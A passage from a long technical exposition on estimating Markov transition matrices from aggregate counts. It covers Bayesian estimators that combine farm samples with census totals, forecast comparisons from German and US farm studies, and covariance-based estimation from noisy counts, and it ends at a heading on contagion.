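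There were also fewer than 15 real observations behind the 15 transitions. The farm totals came from a census held every two or three years, and Zimmermann and Heckelei interpolated the years between, which added equations to the problem but no information about farms. In West Germany, the censuses from 1990 to 2005 recorded six changes.

The most basic objection is that the entropy formula ignores sample size. As Storm and colleagues point out, a prior based on ten farms has the same influence as one based on ten thousand. Suppose that 300 of 400 people tracked from state 1 stay there, and that 4 of 10 people tracked from state 2 move to state 1. The sample then suggests a = 0.75 and b = 0.40, which would take the share in state 1 from 0.60 to 0.61 instead of the observed 0.55. The error is almost certainly in b, which is based on only ten people. Cross-entropy treats the two rows alike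 and gives a = 0.68 and b = 0.35. Weighting each row by its sample size gives a = 0.745 and b = 0.26.

### Weighting the sample by its size

Storm, Heckelei and Ron Mittelhammer built this weighting into a Bayesian estimator, which they circulated in 2011 and published in 2016. The unknowns are the coefficients of logit rows, which link each year's matrix to covariates. If m_ij(t) tracked individuals went from i to j in period t, the probability of their moves is proportional to

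Π_t Π_i Π_j P(i,j,t)^m_ij(t).

This expression serves as the prior. Multiplying it by a normal approximation to the likelihood of the counts gives the posterior distribution of the coefficients. A sample of 400 people therefore has 40 times the weight of a sample of 10. Storm and colleagues acknowledge that calling one factor the prior is a convention, because both are likelihoods for different sets of data.

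The tracked individuals are usually also among those counted, so an exact calculation would exclude any flow table that contradicts their known moves. This seldom excludes many tables. For the 1,000 farms of the first example, 401 flow tables fit the totals, with between 150 and 550 farms staying in state 1. Tracking 40 farms from state 1, where 30 stay and ten leave, rules out none of the 401. Storm and colleagues therefore kept the ordinary likelihood of the counts. This uses the data on tracked individuals twice, which matters little when they are a small part of the population.

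The posterior mean has no simple formula, so Storm and colleagues estimated it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which proposes small random steps through the possible coefficient values. It always accepts a step to a more probable point and sometimes accepts a step to a less probable one. The average of the points it visits approximates the posterior mean.

The estimator can also combine yearly records with a census held every few years. The matrix from one census to the next is the product of the yearly matrices between them, so the likelihood compares each census with the one before it, and no interpolation is necessary. In the two-state example, the probability of being in state 1 after two years is

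0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625

for someone who started there, and 0.375 for someone who started in state 2. These take a share of 0.60 directly to 0.525. Here the yearly sample does something that the census could not do, however many censuses there were. Yearly probabilities of a = 0.25 and b = 0.75 produce exactly the same two-year matrix as a = 0.75 and b = 0.25, so counts taken every second year can never distinguish a population in which a quarter move each year from one in which three quarters do. A handful of yearly records would settle it.

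### The simulation

To measure how much a sample helps, Storm and colleagues extended their simulation of 10,000 individuals over 100 periods, in which the counts alone had given poor estimates. They added the full histories of 100, 500 or 1,000 randomly chosen individuals to the counts. For each setting they drew ten sets of true coefficients and simulated each set 20 times. The table shows the sum of squared errors in the coefficients for the ordered logit, again excluding the runs that had visibly failed.

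| States | Counts only | With 100 individuals | With 500 | With 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.431 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 1.979 | 0.039 | 0.010 | 0.005 |

With five states, adding data on 100 tracked individuals cut the squared error by a factor of about 50. The typical error in each of the 45 coefficients fell from 0.21 to 0.03. The true coefficients of the covariates lay between −1 and 1. The gain was smaller for the multinomial logit with four states, where 100 individuals roughly halved the error, from 0.094 to 0.044.

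In the ordered model, much of the improvement from adding a sample seems to come from keeping the algorithm on track rather than from the extra information. With five states and no sample, the reported posterior variance was 0.058, but the actual squared error was 34 times as large. If the model were correct and the algorithm had explored the posterior properly, the two would be much closer. Probably the algorithm often settled around the wrong coefficients, and the tracked individuals kept it near the right ones. Storm and colleagues found the same instability in the multinomial logit, where with four states they had to drop 34 of 200 runs without a sample and none with 100 individuals. They suggested that better algorithms might work with the counts alone.

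The samples also contained more data than the number of people suggests, since following 100 people for 100 periods yields about 10,000 observed transitions. All of these came from a perfectly random sample and a model known to be correct. Real surveys rarely have any of these advantages.

### West German farms, 1989 to 2008

Storm and colleagues then applied the estimator to seven West German states, using the yearly accounts of sample farms from 1989 to 2008 and the eight censuses from 1990 to 2007. They needed both sources because the accounts show which farms grew or changed specialisation but not which ones closed, while the census gives totals every two or three years without following individual farms. The covariates represented the EU farm policy reforms of 1993, 2000 and 2003.

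To represent entry and exit, Storm and colleagues needed a count of the farms outside the industry. They assumed that the total number of farms, inside and outside it, was 20 percent more than the largest number of active farms in any census. The choice is arbitrary, but it mainly affects the probabilities of entry. The table gives the yearly probabilities for three size classes, in percent and averaged over regions and years.

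| Size class | Sample farms only: small, medium, large | Sample and census: closed, small, medium, large |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 90, 10, 0 | 11, 85, 5, 0 |
| Medium | 5, 91, 4 | 0, 7, 86, 7 |
| Large | 0, 9, 91 | 15, 0, 5, 79 |

The estimated exit rates are strange, with large farms closing most often, at 15 percent a year, and medium farms never closing. Storm and colleagues conceded that the estimates might be too high for large farms and too low for medium ones, but noted that the total number of exits fits the censuses well.

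As with the Danish pig farms, the census totals are the same whether a medium farm closes or a medium farm becomes large while a large one closes, and the sample contains no closures. In the combined estimate, 7 percent of medium farms become large each year, compared with 4 percent in the sample, so the estimate is closer to the second explanation.

The prior may have made matters worse. Storm and colleagues meant it to carry no information about exits, so they included only the moves between active classes. But their formula multiplies the probabilities of those moves without dividing them by the probability of staying in business, so each tracked farm counts as evidence that farms do not close. With 100 tracked farms in a class, the prior gives an exit rate of zero about 170 times as much weight as a rate of 5 percent. This effect is strongest in the classes with the most tracked farms.

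A second analysis sorted the farms by specialisation, and its results look more sensible. In the sample, 96 percent of dairy farms were still dairy farms a year later. With the census added, 92 percent were still dairy farms and 4 percent had closed, so 96 percent of the survivors had kept their specialisation. The rows for cereal and pig farms, other crop farms and mixed farms follow the same pattern to within a few percentage points. The estimates of moves between active farm types therefore come almost entirely from the sample, with the census adding the closures. The fitted farm numbers follow the censuses closely, but those censuses were used in the estimation. A later test on withheld censuses showed how well the method forecasts.

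### When past records mislead

Weighting a sample by its size is right only if the sample is representative. Suppose that people who change state are half as likely to be found for a second interview. Of 80 people who start in state 1, 60 stay and 20 leave, and the interviewer finds all 60 who stayed but only 10 who left. The estimate is a = 60/70, or 0.86, and the count equation then gives b = 0.09. Together they imply that 12 percent of the population moves each period, but the true figure is 25 percent. A sample a hundred times as large would give the same wrong answer with a tenth of the standard error, so it would outweigh the counts even more.

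A researcher can sometimes detect such a bias from the counts. Suppose the interviewer also follows people from state 2 and has the same difficulty finding those who moved, so that the sample gives b = 0.14. The two estimates then predict a share of 0.57, but the observed share is 0.55. If the population starts at its steady state, however, the predicted and observed shares are both 0.50, and the bias goes undetected. European farm accounts could have such a bias, because the sampling plan balances regions, sizes and specialisations but does not guarantee that the chosen farms are typical in how often they move between states.

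Tracked farms may also influence one another. Both factors in the Bayesian estimator multiply probabilities as if each farm's transitions were independent of the others', but farmland is nearly fixed in supply, so one farm can usually expand only when another shrinks or closes. Storm (2014), in *Methods of analysis and empirical evidence of farm structural change*, studied nearly all Norwegian farms in 1999 and 2009 and found that a farm was less likely to survive if its neighbours received larger subsidies. When farms are linked like this, a hundred neighbouring farms provide less information than a hundred scattered ones, and the estimator gives them too much weight. The estimated matrix can also forecast more farmland than a region has.

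Old records create a different problem, because the probabilities may have changed since. Suppose earlier records gave a = 0.75, but people now move less and the true values are a = 0.85 and b = 0.10. These also take the share from 0.60 to 0.55. With the old value of a, an analyst gets b = 0.25 and a perfect fit, but estimates that 25 percent of people move when only 13 percent do. Using past values to set a range is safer but can fail in the same way. If a was between 0.70 and 0.80 in every earlier period, a linear program with those limits gives a range for b of 0.175 to 0.325, which excludes the true value. The program gives no warning, because some matrices satisfy all the conditions. An analyst can give old records less weight, for example by treating 400 past moves as if they were 100, but cannot tell from a single transition how much less to give them.

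Using the same prior every year can also hide change over time. Zimmermann and Heckelei (2010), in *Structural change of European dairy farms*, estimated a separate matrix for each year from 1995 to 2005 in 94 regions, and used the sample's transitions, averaged over all years, as the prior for each. The probability that a farm with fewer than 20 cows stayed in that size class varied much less between years (standard deviation 0.012) than between regions (0.094). They warned that the fixed prior might explain part of this stability. Exit rates fluctuated from year to year, so the counts could still change some of the estimates.

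Some past changes are also unlikely to recur. In parts of East Germany the number of farms rose after reunification because new farms replaced the collectives that broke up. A matrix estimated from those years would forecast that new farms keep forming this way, although the collectives no longer exist.

Finally, the categories themselves may shift. Farm numbers fell in most of western Europe between 1990 and 2005 but rose in central and southern Spain. Zimmermann and Heckelei suggest that some Spanish farms had been too small for the accountancy network and then grew past its minimum size. These farms appear as new in the model, although their owners may have been farming for decades. Size classes defined by the value of output, like those in the German study, are another source of false moves. If officials revise the standard value of a hectare of wheat, a farm can change class even though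 its planting has not changed.

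## How well the estimated matrices forecast later counts

Most analysts who estimate a transition matrix want to know how many farms or voters will be in each state a few years from now. Comparing an estimated matrix's forecasts with the next count also tests the matrix without records of individual moves.

### How doubt about the matrix enters the forecast

To forecast one period ahead, the analyst multiplies the latest shares by the matrix, as in the basic equation. Multiplying the result by the matrix again gives the forecast for the period after that. With the shares written as a row, the forecast k periods ahead is

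s(t+k) = s(t) Pᵏ.

If the matrix changes over time, the analyst multiplies by each period's matrix in turn, and must first forecast any covariates that shift it.

Suppose that the only known transition is the one from 0.60 to 0.55, so that every pair with 0.60a + 0.40b = 0.55 fits. All of these pairs agree on where a share of 0.60 leads. They disagree only about the effect of starting from 0.55 instead, and the next share is

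0.55 − 0.05(a − b).

The forecast change is therefore the last change multiplied by a − b, which lies between −0.75 and 0.917. Each later change is a − b times the one before it, so the differences between the forecasts accumulate.

| Periods after the share of 0.55 | Lowest forecast | Highest forecast | True matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.588 | 0.525 |
| 2 | 0.462 | 0.563 | 0.513 |
| 5 | 0.356 | 0.577 | 0.502 |
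| 10 | 0.230 | 0.570 | 0.500 |
| Steady state | 0 | 0.571 | 0.500 |

The same reasoning works for any number of states. When a matrix reproduces the last transition exactly, its forecast for the next period is the latest shares plus the product of the last change in the shares and the matrix. If the shares have hardly moved, all the feasible matrices give nearly the same forecast. For example, if there are two states and the share in one moves from 0.51 to 0.505, its next share must lie between 0.500 and 0.510, although its steady state can be anywhere from 0 to 0.507.

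Forecasts for individual farms, however, can be far off even one period ahead. The counts are consistent with any probability from 0.25 to 0.917 that a farm now in state 1 will still be there next year. A ministry can use an undetermined matrix to forecast the number of farms a year or two ahead, but not to forecast how many farmers will need help with closing.

A linear program can find the range of forecasts one period ahead. Two periods ahead, the forecast contains products of entries, so the analyst has to search the feasible set with another method or draw many matrices from a posterior distribution and forecast with each. Forecasting with the average matrix is inadequate because the result can differ from the average of the forecasts. For example, if every pair on the feasible line is equally likely, the average steady state is 0.509, but the average pair (a = 0.58, b = 0.50) has a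 steady state of 0.545.

Forecasts contain random error even when the matrix is known. Thorburn (1980), in *Forecasting the agricultural structure using empirical transition matrices*, derived the standard deviation of this error for farms that move independently. For 2,000 individuals in the two-state case, it is about 1.0 percentage point after one period and never exceeds 1.1. Over long horizons, uncertainty about the matrix matters far more.

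### Two matrices from the same American censuses

*The Changing Distribution of Farms by Size* (Edwards, Smith and Peterson, 1985) linked the records of 1.2 million farms that appeared in both the 1974 and 1978 US censuses of agriculture. Another 1.1 million farms from 1974 had no match. Some had closed, and others had probably continued under a new identification number. The study therefore built two matrices, both of which reproduce the 1978 counts exactly. One assumes that all the unmatched farms had closed, and the other that about 749,000 of them had continued.

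| | All unmatched farms closed | Most unmatched farms continued |
|---|---|---|
| Farms of 500–999 acres that close within four years | 39% | 0.6% |
| Forecast number of farms of that size in 1982 | 215,331 | 215,111 |
| Forecast number of all farms in 1982 | 2.24 million | 2.21 million |
| Forecast number of all farms in 2000 | 2.23 million | 2.07 million |
| Steady state, all farms | 2.23 million | 1.90 million |

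The two closure rates differ by a factor of more than 60, yet the forecasts for 1982 differ by only 220 farms. The 1982 census found 203,925 farms of that size and 2.24 million in all. To match the census distribution, 3.7 percent of farms would have to change class in the first forecast, 3.2 percent in the second, and 4.5 percent if the 1978 shares were carried forward unchanged. Both matrices therefore forecast the distribution slightly better than assuming no change.

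### Counts alone against observed transitions

Two studies of dairy farms compared matrices estimated from observed transitions with matrices estimated from counts alone. For the second kind, they used rules that Ronald Krenz devised in 1964 for farms in North Dakota. Krenz assumed that farms in the largest class stay there, that any growth in a class comes from the class just below, and that all other losses are closures. These rules set most of the matrix to zero, so two censuses are enough to determine the rest.

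Ching, Davulis and Frick (1974), in *An Evaluation of Different Ways of Projecting Farm Size Distributions*, had records of every dairy farm in New Hampshire because the state tested all cows for brucellosis each year. Using data from 1961 to 1966, they estimated one matrix from observed transitions and another from counts alone with Krenz's rules, then forecast the six size classes for 1971. The square root of the sum of squared errors in the number of farms was 42.8 with observed transitions and 66.5 with Krenz's rules. Applying the 1966 shares to the same projected total of 690 farms would have given an error of about 107, so even the matrix from counts alone forecast much better than assuming constant shares.

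However, the moves behind that forecast were wrong. Krenz's rules implied that no farm with 50 to 74 cows closed between 1961 and 1966, but 35 of 126 did. They also implied that no farm with 20 to 29 cows grew or shrank, but 101 of 530 grew and 62 shrank. When Ching and colleagues measured the errors in cows, which gives more weight to large farms, the counts-only forecast was better. A single forecast of six numbers cannot settle which method is better, but it shows that a matrix can forecast counts fairly well even when it gets the moves wrong.

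Stavins and Stanton (1980), in *Alternative Procedures for Estimating the Size Distribution of Farms*, compared nine methods on a sample of 1,000 New York dairy farms. They used data from 1968 to 1974 to forecast the sizes of the 640 farms still selling milk in 1977. The two best forecasts used observed transitions, with errors of 27.0 for a matrix that varied with the ratio of milk to feed prices and 34.5 for a constant one. Krenz's rules, which estimate the matrix from counts alone, had an error of 56.5, compared with 48.6 for a simple trend in each class, which ignores movement between classes.

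### American projections for 1982, 1986 and 2000

Longer-range forecasts were much less accurate. Smith collected the main projections of American farm numbers made up to 1986. Three used only counts. Two of these followed Krenz's rules, and the third, by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, applied restricted least squares to census data from 1969 to 1982. Those censuses give only three transitions for five sales classes, so other matrices probably fitted the data just as well.

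| Basis of the projection | Farms projected for 2000 |
|---|---|
| Counts, 1959–64, Krenz's rules | 1.04 million |
| Counts up to 1974, Krenz's rules | 1.86 million |
| Counts, 1969–82, restricted least squares | 1.25 million |
| Observed transitions, 1974–78 | 2.29 million (for 1998) |

USDA's *American Farms* reports about 1.9 million farms in 1997, and the department's annual estimate for 1996, in *Farms and Land in Farms*, was 2.06 million. The congressional projection would have required about a third of all farms to disappear in three years. The second projection was close but did poorly at shorter range. Its forecast for 1980 was 2.52 million farms, while the 1978 and 1982 censuses both found about 2.25 million.

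Changes in the rate of decline contributed to these errors, as did the choice among feasible matrices. Farm numbers fell by 2.7 percent a year from 1935 to 1974 and by 0.4 percent a year over the next eight years. A constant matrix fitted to the earlier period projected that the fast decline would continue. The matrix from observed transitions came from four stable years, and its projection for 1998 was 11 to 20 percent too high.

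Smith tried to let the matrix respond to such changes. Smith used the transitions observed in each of nine regions in 1974–78, among nine sales classes and a state for people outside farming. A logit model for each row of the matrix related regional differences in the transition probabilities to the share of farmers over 65, the share with substantial work off the farm, and the growth of incomes outside farming. Smith then put later national values of these covariates into the model to get matrices for 1978–82 and 1982–86.

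The error measure adds up the absolute errors in all sales classes and divides by the actual number of farms, so a farm placed in the wrong class counts twice. Smith compared the two Markov models for each four-year step. The published counts also make it possible to compare the models with a forecast of no change and with forecasts made eight years ahead.

| Forecast | Constant matrix | Time-varying matrix | No change |
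|---|---|---|---|
| 1982, from 1978 | 14.2% | 13.2% | 14.7% |
| 1986, from 1982 | 17.0% | 14.2% | 8.0% |
| 1986, from 1978 | 21.2% | 17.7% | 20.9% |

The time-varying matrix forecast more accurately than the constant one every time. The number of farms with sales of $20,000 to $99,999 rose after 1974 and then fell. The time-varying matrix predicted a fall, though one period late, while the constant matrix predicted a continued rise. But the time-varying forecasts had the advantage of using growth in nonfarm incomes from the forecast period itself, which a real forecaster would not have known.

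Both matrices forecast the 1986 counts much less accurately than the no-change forecast did, because they moved the counts back towards the pattern of the late 1970s. The number of farms with sales under $2,500 rose from 536,000 in 1982 to 580,000 in 1986, but the constant matrix forecast 438,000. Some of the growth may have come from how farms were counted, since officials classified places as farms by potential as well as actual sales, and the 1986 figures came from a separate annual survey. Whatever the cause, a matrix estimated from old transitions can forecast less accurately than assuming no change when the shares have since moved away from its steady state.

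### The German test of 2015

*Short Term Prediction of Agricultural Structural Change using Farm Accountancy Data Network* (Storm, Heckelei and colleagues, 2015) contains the most thorough comparison with simple forecasts. The European Commission needed farm numbers for the years between farm surveys. The study used the Bayesian estimator that combines yearly farm accounts with those surveys, and a more reliable algorithm for exploring the posterior.

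Storm and colleagues forecast farm counts in three size classes for seven West German states, withholding the survey they were trying to predict. They forecast 2003 from 2000, 2005 from 2003 and 2007 from 2005, for all farms together and for crop, livestock and mixed farms separately, which makes 252 forecasts. The covariates included unemployment, the share of farmers over 60, the profitability of cereals and milk, and the dates of three policy reforms. They compared the results with three simpler forecasts: no change since the last survey, a straight line fitted to the earlier counts, and a geometric trend, which is a straight line fitted to the logarithms of those counts.

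A miss of 400 farms is serious in a class of 1,000 and trivial in one of 50,000, so the study scaled each error. The absolute scaled error is

|forecast − actual| / (average absolute change between successive surveys).

Suppose the number of medium farms in a state usually changes by 500 between surveys. A forecast that misses by 400 then has a scaled error of 0.8, and one that misses by 1,000 has a scaled error of 2. The table shows the mean scaled errors.

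| Farms | Markov model | No change | Linear trend | Geometric trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All farms | 1.05 | 1.14 | 1.36 | 2.30 |
| Crop | 1.90 | 1.12 | 1.71 | 2.85 |
| Livestock | 1.44 | 1.73 | 1.68 | 1.78 |
| Mixed | 1.46 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 2.93 |
| Four groups pooled | 1.46 | 1.35 | 1.59 | 2.46 |

The Markov model clearly beat the geometric trend, but it did no better overall than assuming no change. The gap between 1.46 and 1.35 is small compared with the spread of the errors (standard deviation about 2 for both methods), so the test does not show that assuming no change is better either. The median errors were 0.85 for the Markov model and 0.62 for no change.

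The Markov model also used more information than the other methods. Farm accounts appear sooner than surveys, so its forecast for 2003 used sampled transitions up to 2003, while the other methods used no data later than 2000. Storm and colleagues did not run the model with the survey counts alone, so the test cannot show how much the sampled transitions helped. They also did not report how often the later counts fell within the model's posterior forecast ranges, which would have tested whether those ranges were too narrow or too wide.

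### Why no change is hard to beat

Storm and colleagues concluded that farm structure is fairly stable over two or three years and follows no clear trend. The scaled errors support this only in part. A no-change forecast would have a mean scaled error of exactly 1 over all seven intervals between the surveys. Over the three forecast intervals its mean was 1.35, which implies that the numbers changed more than usual, but its median was 0.62, which implies that a few large changes account for this. Most changes were small, and a forecast of change beats a no-change forecast only if it gets the direction right and predicts less than twice the actual change. If a class shrinks by 50 farms, a forecast that it will shrink by 110 is off by 60, while a no-change forecast is off by 50.

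No method could have removed all of the error, because some of the apparent changes were sampling error. Only the 1990 and 2000 surveys covered every farm; those of 2003, 2005 and 2007 were samples.

Markov models also tend to forecast too much movement, because some individuals in a state hardly ever leave it. Saint-Cyr and Piet (2015), in *Movers and stayers in the farming sector*, split French farms into "stayers", which never leave their size class, and "movers", which follow a Markov chain. From 2,170 farms tracked for eleven years, they estimated that 29 to 65 percent of farms were stayers, depending on the size class. The ordinary Markov chain and the mixed model gave almost identical matrices for a single year, but the mixed model fitted the farms' histories much better. In the version published in 2017, they estimated both models from observed transitions up to 2010 and reported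 that the mixed model also forecast the distributions of farm sizes in 2011 to 2013 better.

A variant of the two-state case shows how stayers can make a forecast wrong. Of 1,000 farms, 600 are in state 1 and 400 in state 2. Half of the farms in each state are stayers, which never move, and the other half move with probability 0.5 in every period. After one period, 450 of the 600 are still in state 1 and 100 of the 400 have joined them, so the observed transitions again give a = 0.75 and b = 0.25, and the share in state 1 falls from 0.60 to 0.55. The constant matrix then forecasts a share of 0.525 after the next period and 0.50 in the long run. But the movers are now divided evenly between the two states, so the expected share stays at 0.55 and the forecast of no change is correct.

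An analyst with only the counts would forecast the share better here than one who had followed every farm for a single period. Shares of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.55 give a = b = 0.55, and this matrix forecasts the share correctly at every horizon. But it also implies that 49 percent of farms change state every period, when the true figure is 25 percent, and that any farm could be in either state a year from now, although half of them will never move.

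## What fluctuations and contagion add to the counts, from 2016

Counts in a population at its steady state still change slightly from date to date, because the numbers leaving and joining a state rarely balance exactly. Take 1,000 farms with a = 0.75 and b = 0.25, so that state 1 holds 500 farms on average, and suppose that by chance it now holds 520. On average, 390 of the 520 stay and 120 of the other 480 join them, so the expected count at the next date is 510, and half of the excess is expected to remain. If only 1 percent of the farms moved each period, nearly all of the excess would be expected to remain, and if half of them moved, none would.

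| Farms that move each period | a and b | Expected count after a count of 520 | Correlation between successive counts | Typical change between counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 and 0.01 | 520 | 0.98 | 3 farms |
| 25% | 0.75 and 0.25 | 510 | 0.50 | 16 farms |
| 50% | 0.50 and 0.50 | 500 | 0 | 22 farms |
| 75% | 0.25 and 0.75 | 490 | −0.50 | 27 farms |

The long-run average is 500 in every row, but the fluctuations differ. With two states the correlation between successive counts equals a − b. If s is the steady-state share of state 1, then

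a = s + (1 − s)(a − b) and b = s − s(a − b),

so the share and the correlation together determine both probabilities.

### Exact counts, 1983 and 1984

Van Der Plas (1983), in *On the Estimation of the Parameters of Markov Probability Models*, proved that the probabilities governing a series of exact counts determine the transition matrix uniquely. The proof also shows that estimates from Miller's regression, now called conditional least squares because it predicts each count from the one before, approach the true matrix as the series grows longer. The regression works even at the steady state because the actual counts keep fluctuating around their expected values, which gives it slightly different counts to predict from.

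In the same year, *Estimation in Markov Models from Aggregate Data* (Kalbfleisch, Lawless and Vollmer, 1983) extended the regression to individuals who can move at any moment and to populations that newcomers join during the study. Kalbfleisch and Lawless (1984) gave general results on how such estimates behave when there are many dates and many individuals. *Estimation for aggregate models* (McLeish, 1984) derived a weighted version of the regression from a different starting point, the slope of the likelihood for complete records.

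These methods use only the averages and covariances of the counts, because the exact likelihood requires a sum over all possible flow tables. This simplification loses very little unless the population is tiny. *On inference from Markov chain macro-data using transforms* (Crowder and Stephens, 2011) matches the whole distribution of the counts through its generating function, a formula that encodes every probability. In simulations, this improved on the simpler methods for populations of up to about 25. With so few individuals, an analyst could probably compute the exact likelihood anyway.

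An analyst loses much more information by not knowing who moved. According to Pasanisi and colleagues, J. F. Lawless and D. L. McLeish (Biometrika, 1984) worked out which quantities can be estimated from long series of counts almost as well as from complete records. The steady-state shares are one such quantity, since the best estimate of them from a long series is essentially the average count in each state, which doesn't require a record of moves.

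The probability of staying is harder to estimate from counts. For the 1,000 farms at their steady state, 100 exact counts give a standard error of about 0.04 for a. Records of which farms moved in a single period give a standard error of 0.02, which would take about 500 counts to match. With 20 yearly counts, a more realistic number, the estimated proportion of movers is 25 percent, with a standard error of about 10 points. In a series that short, the regression also understates the correlation by about 0.12 on average, which makes the estimated proportion of movers about 6 points too high.

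### Noisy counts of the same population, 2016

The regression assumes exact counts. Bernstein and Sheldon (2016), in *Consistently Estimating Markov Chains with Noisy Aggregate Data*, looked for an estimator that works with imperfect counts, for uses such as volunteers' counts of migrating birds and location data that companies aggregate to protect privacy. In their model, N individuals move independently under a constant matrix for T dates, and an observer makes an imperfect count at each date. The whole process repeats K times. Every run starts at the steady state because that is the hardest case.

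Their estimator rests on the covariance between the count in state i at one date and the count in state j at the next. Each count is a sum over individuals, of 1 for everyone in the state and 0 for everyone else. The covariance of two sums is the sum of the covariances for every pair of individuals, and two different individuals contribute nothing because they move independently. What remains is N times the covariance for a single individual:

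Cov[n_i(t), n_j(t+1)] = N [J(i,j) − s_i s_j].

Here J(i,j) is the probability that an individual is in state i at one date and in state j at the next, and s_i is the steady-state share of state i. Rearranging gives

J(i,j) = Cov[n_i(t), n_j(t+1)] / N + s_i s_j, and P(i,j) = J(i,j) / s_i.

For the 1,000 farms, successive counts of state 1 have a covariance of 125, so J(1,1) = 0.125 + 0.25 = 0.375. Dividing by the share of 0.5 gives a = 0.75. The estimator puts the observed averages and covariances into this formula.

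Conditional least squares uses the same products of successive counts but divides by the observed variation within each date, which includes the noise. This is why sampling error made people seem to move more often in the earlier example of yearly surveys. Noise that is independent from date to date adds nothing to the covariance between dates, so the new estimator avoids the distortion. The analyst only needs to know how the average observed count relates to the true one. If an observer sees each individual with probability α, the observed covariance is α² times the true one, so dividing by α² corrects it. The probability can differ between states.

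The observer can also estimate α from the totals. If they see 500 individuals on average, with a variance of 250, then α = 1 − 250/500 = 0.5 and the population is 1,000. But the correction fails if the same individuals are missing every time. Suppose a survey follows one fixed half of the farms, but the analyst believes it draws a new half at each date. The analyst then wrongly doubles the covariance and estimates a = 1 and b = 0, which would mean that nobody moves.

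Bernstein and Sheldon proved that the estimates converge to the true matrix as either T or K grows. They simulated random matrices with ten states and a population of 100, for up to 10,000 dates and 50 repetitions. With exact counts, the squared error of both methods fell in proportion to 1/(TK). With noisy counts, the error of conditional least squares stopped falling at a level that depended on the amount of noise. The new estimator's error kept falling at the same rate, except under the heaviest noise, where it fell more slowly.

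They also tested the simplified likelihood that MacRae proposed in 1977 for repeated samples. It treats the counts at different dates as unrelated, so at the steady state any matrix with the right steady-state shares fits equally well. It found those shares faster than the other methods, but it never found the matrix. Its error was slightly larger than that of a crude guess with every row equal to the steady-state shares. A statistician pointed out in a 2012 blog review that the likelihood Pasanisi and colleagues used for aggregate counts is right only when each date's sample consists of different people, so it has the same limitation.

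Population size made almost no difference to the error. A larger population has smaller fluctuations relative to its size, but exact counts record them in full, and their correlation is the same. Replacing the records of M individuals with their totals therefore multiplies the squared error by about M, and offsetting this would take M times as many dates.

An analyst with many parallel populations can also allow the matrix to change over time, by estimating a separate covariance for each pair of dates and, from it, a matrix for each period. The populations serve the same purpose as districts in studies of voting, except that their starting shares differ only by chance.

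### When the fluctuations have other causes

The covariance formula assumes that individuals move independently, so that all the variation comes from chance. In a large population, chance variation is so small that almost any other source of variation can hide it. If the two-state population has a million members, chance alone moves the share of state 1 by about 0.05 percentage points around its average of 50 percent. If prices also move the share up and down by about 0.2 points, with nine-tenths of each movement lasting into the next period, the correlation between successive shares rises from 0.50 to 0.88, and the regression gives a = 0.94 and b = 0.06. Only 6 percent of the population then seems to move each period, when the true figure is 25 percent. Bernstein and Sheldon's formula gives a probability of staying of about 8, which is impossible and so shows that the model is wrong.

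The method also needs many of the same individuals to appear in successive counts. If each count covers a random 1 percent of the population, the correlation in the two-state case drops from 0.50 to about 0.0025. The series would need about 160,000 counts for the standard error to be as small as the correlation. The estimates still converge in theory, but a sample survey of a large country would never have enough counts.

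Cell biologists have even less information, because measuring which genes a cell is using normally destroys it. No cell appears in two samples, so the covariance between dates gives no information about transitions. Suppose a tissue has three cell types in equal numbers, and every day 30 percent of each type turns into the next, in the order 1, 2, 3 and back to 1. The numbers stay equal. They would also stay equal if the cells changed in the opposite order, so samples taken on different days cannot distinguish the two directions. According to *Computational blueprints for cell fate programming*, a 2026 review, trajectories inferred from such snapshots do not establish which cells descend from which, and their value for prediction depends on separate experiments.

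### Counting only some of the states

Sometimes the analyst lacks counts for some states. Gao, Zahran and colleagues (2020), in *Infinity Learning*, wanted to predict how often an overloaded server turns requests away, using logs it keeps only when it is not busy. They point out that without a formula relating the transition rates to one another, the shares of the unrecorded states could be anything.

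For example, suppose a log records an empty queue five times for every three times it records one waiting request. This ratio alone doesn't determine how often the queue holds twenty. The simplest queueing model supplies the missing information by assuming that the server works at a constant speed. The ratio of three to five then equals the arrival rate divided by the service rate, so if 15 requests arrive each second, the server can handle 25. At 50 arrivals per second, the model predicts that the server will refuse about half.

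In simulations where this model was true, Gao and colleagues estimated a service rate of 25.0 to 25.1 against a true value of 25, although they had observed only queues of length zero and one. On test equipment for phone calls, the same model's predictions of the dropped-call rate under heavy load were wrong by 449 percent on average. A more flexible model with 210 unknown rates reduced the average error, but it was still about 93 percent. In the flexible model, the server slowed down as the queue grew, which the simple model did not allow.

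Gourieroux and Jasiak worked out exactly how much a partial count reveals when the shares are still changing. They assumed a population so large that chance fluctuations vanish, a constant matrix with three states, and data on the share of state 3 alone. The basic equation for state 3 involves the share of state 2, which nobody observes. But the three shares sum to 1, so two successive values of s_3 determine the missing share in terms of the unknown probabilities. Substituting it into the basic equation for state 2 gives a rule that contains only the observed share:

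s_3(t+2) = A + B s_3(t+1) + C s_3(t).

A long series determines only A, B and C, three numbers for six unknown probabilities. These numbers determine the steady-state share of state 3, which is A/(1 − B − C), and the two factors by which departures from the steady state shrink each period, the equivalent of a − b in the two-state case. If the population is already at its steady state, the series determines only the steady-state share, and five of the six unknowns remain free.

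Gourieroux and Jasiak add that the matrix can generally be recovered if nobody moves backward, since this rule leaves three unknowns to match the three numbers. Their formulas do not support this. Under this rule, everyone eventually ends up in state 3, so A + B + C equals 1 and the series supplies only two independent numbers. These are the probabilities of staying in state 1 and of staying in state 2, and the series does not show which is which.

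Suppose everyone in a population starts healthy and only deaths are recorded. In one version, 10 percent of healthy people fall ill each period and 20 percent of the ill die. In the other, 20 percent fall ill and 10 percent of the ill die. In both, 0, 2 and 5.4 percent of the population are dead after one, two and three periods, and the death records stay identical in every later period. Yet after two periods, 17 percent of the first population is ill, compared with 34 percent of the second. If healthy people can also die directly, and nobody knows how many were ill at the start, a continuous range of matrices fits the recorded deaths.

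### Contagion

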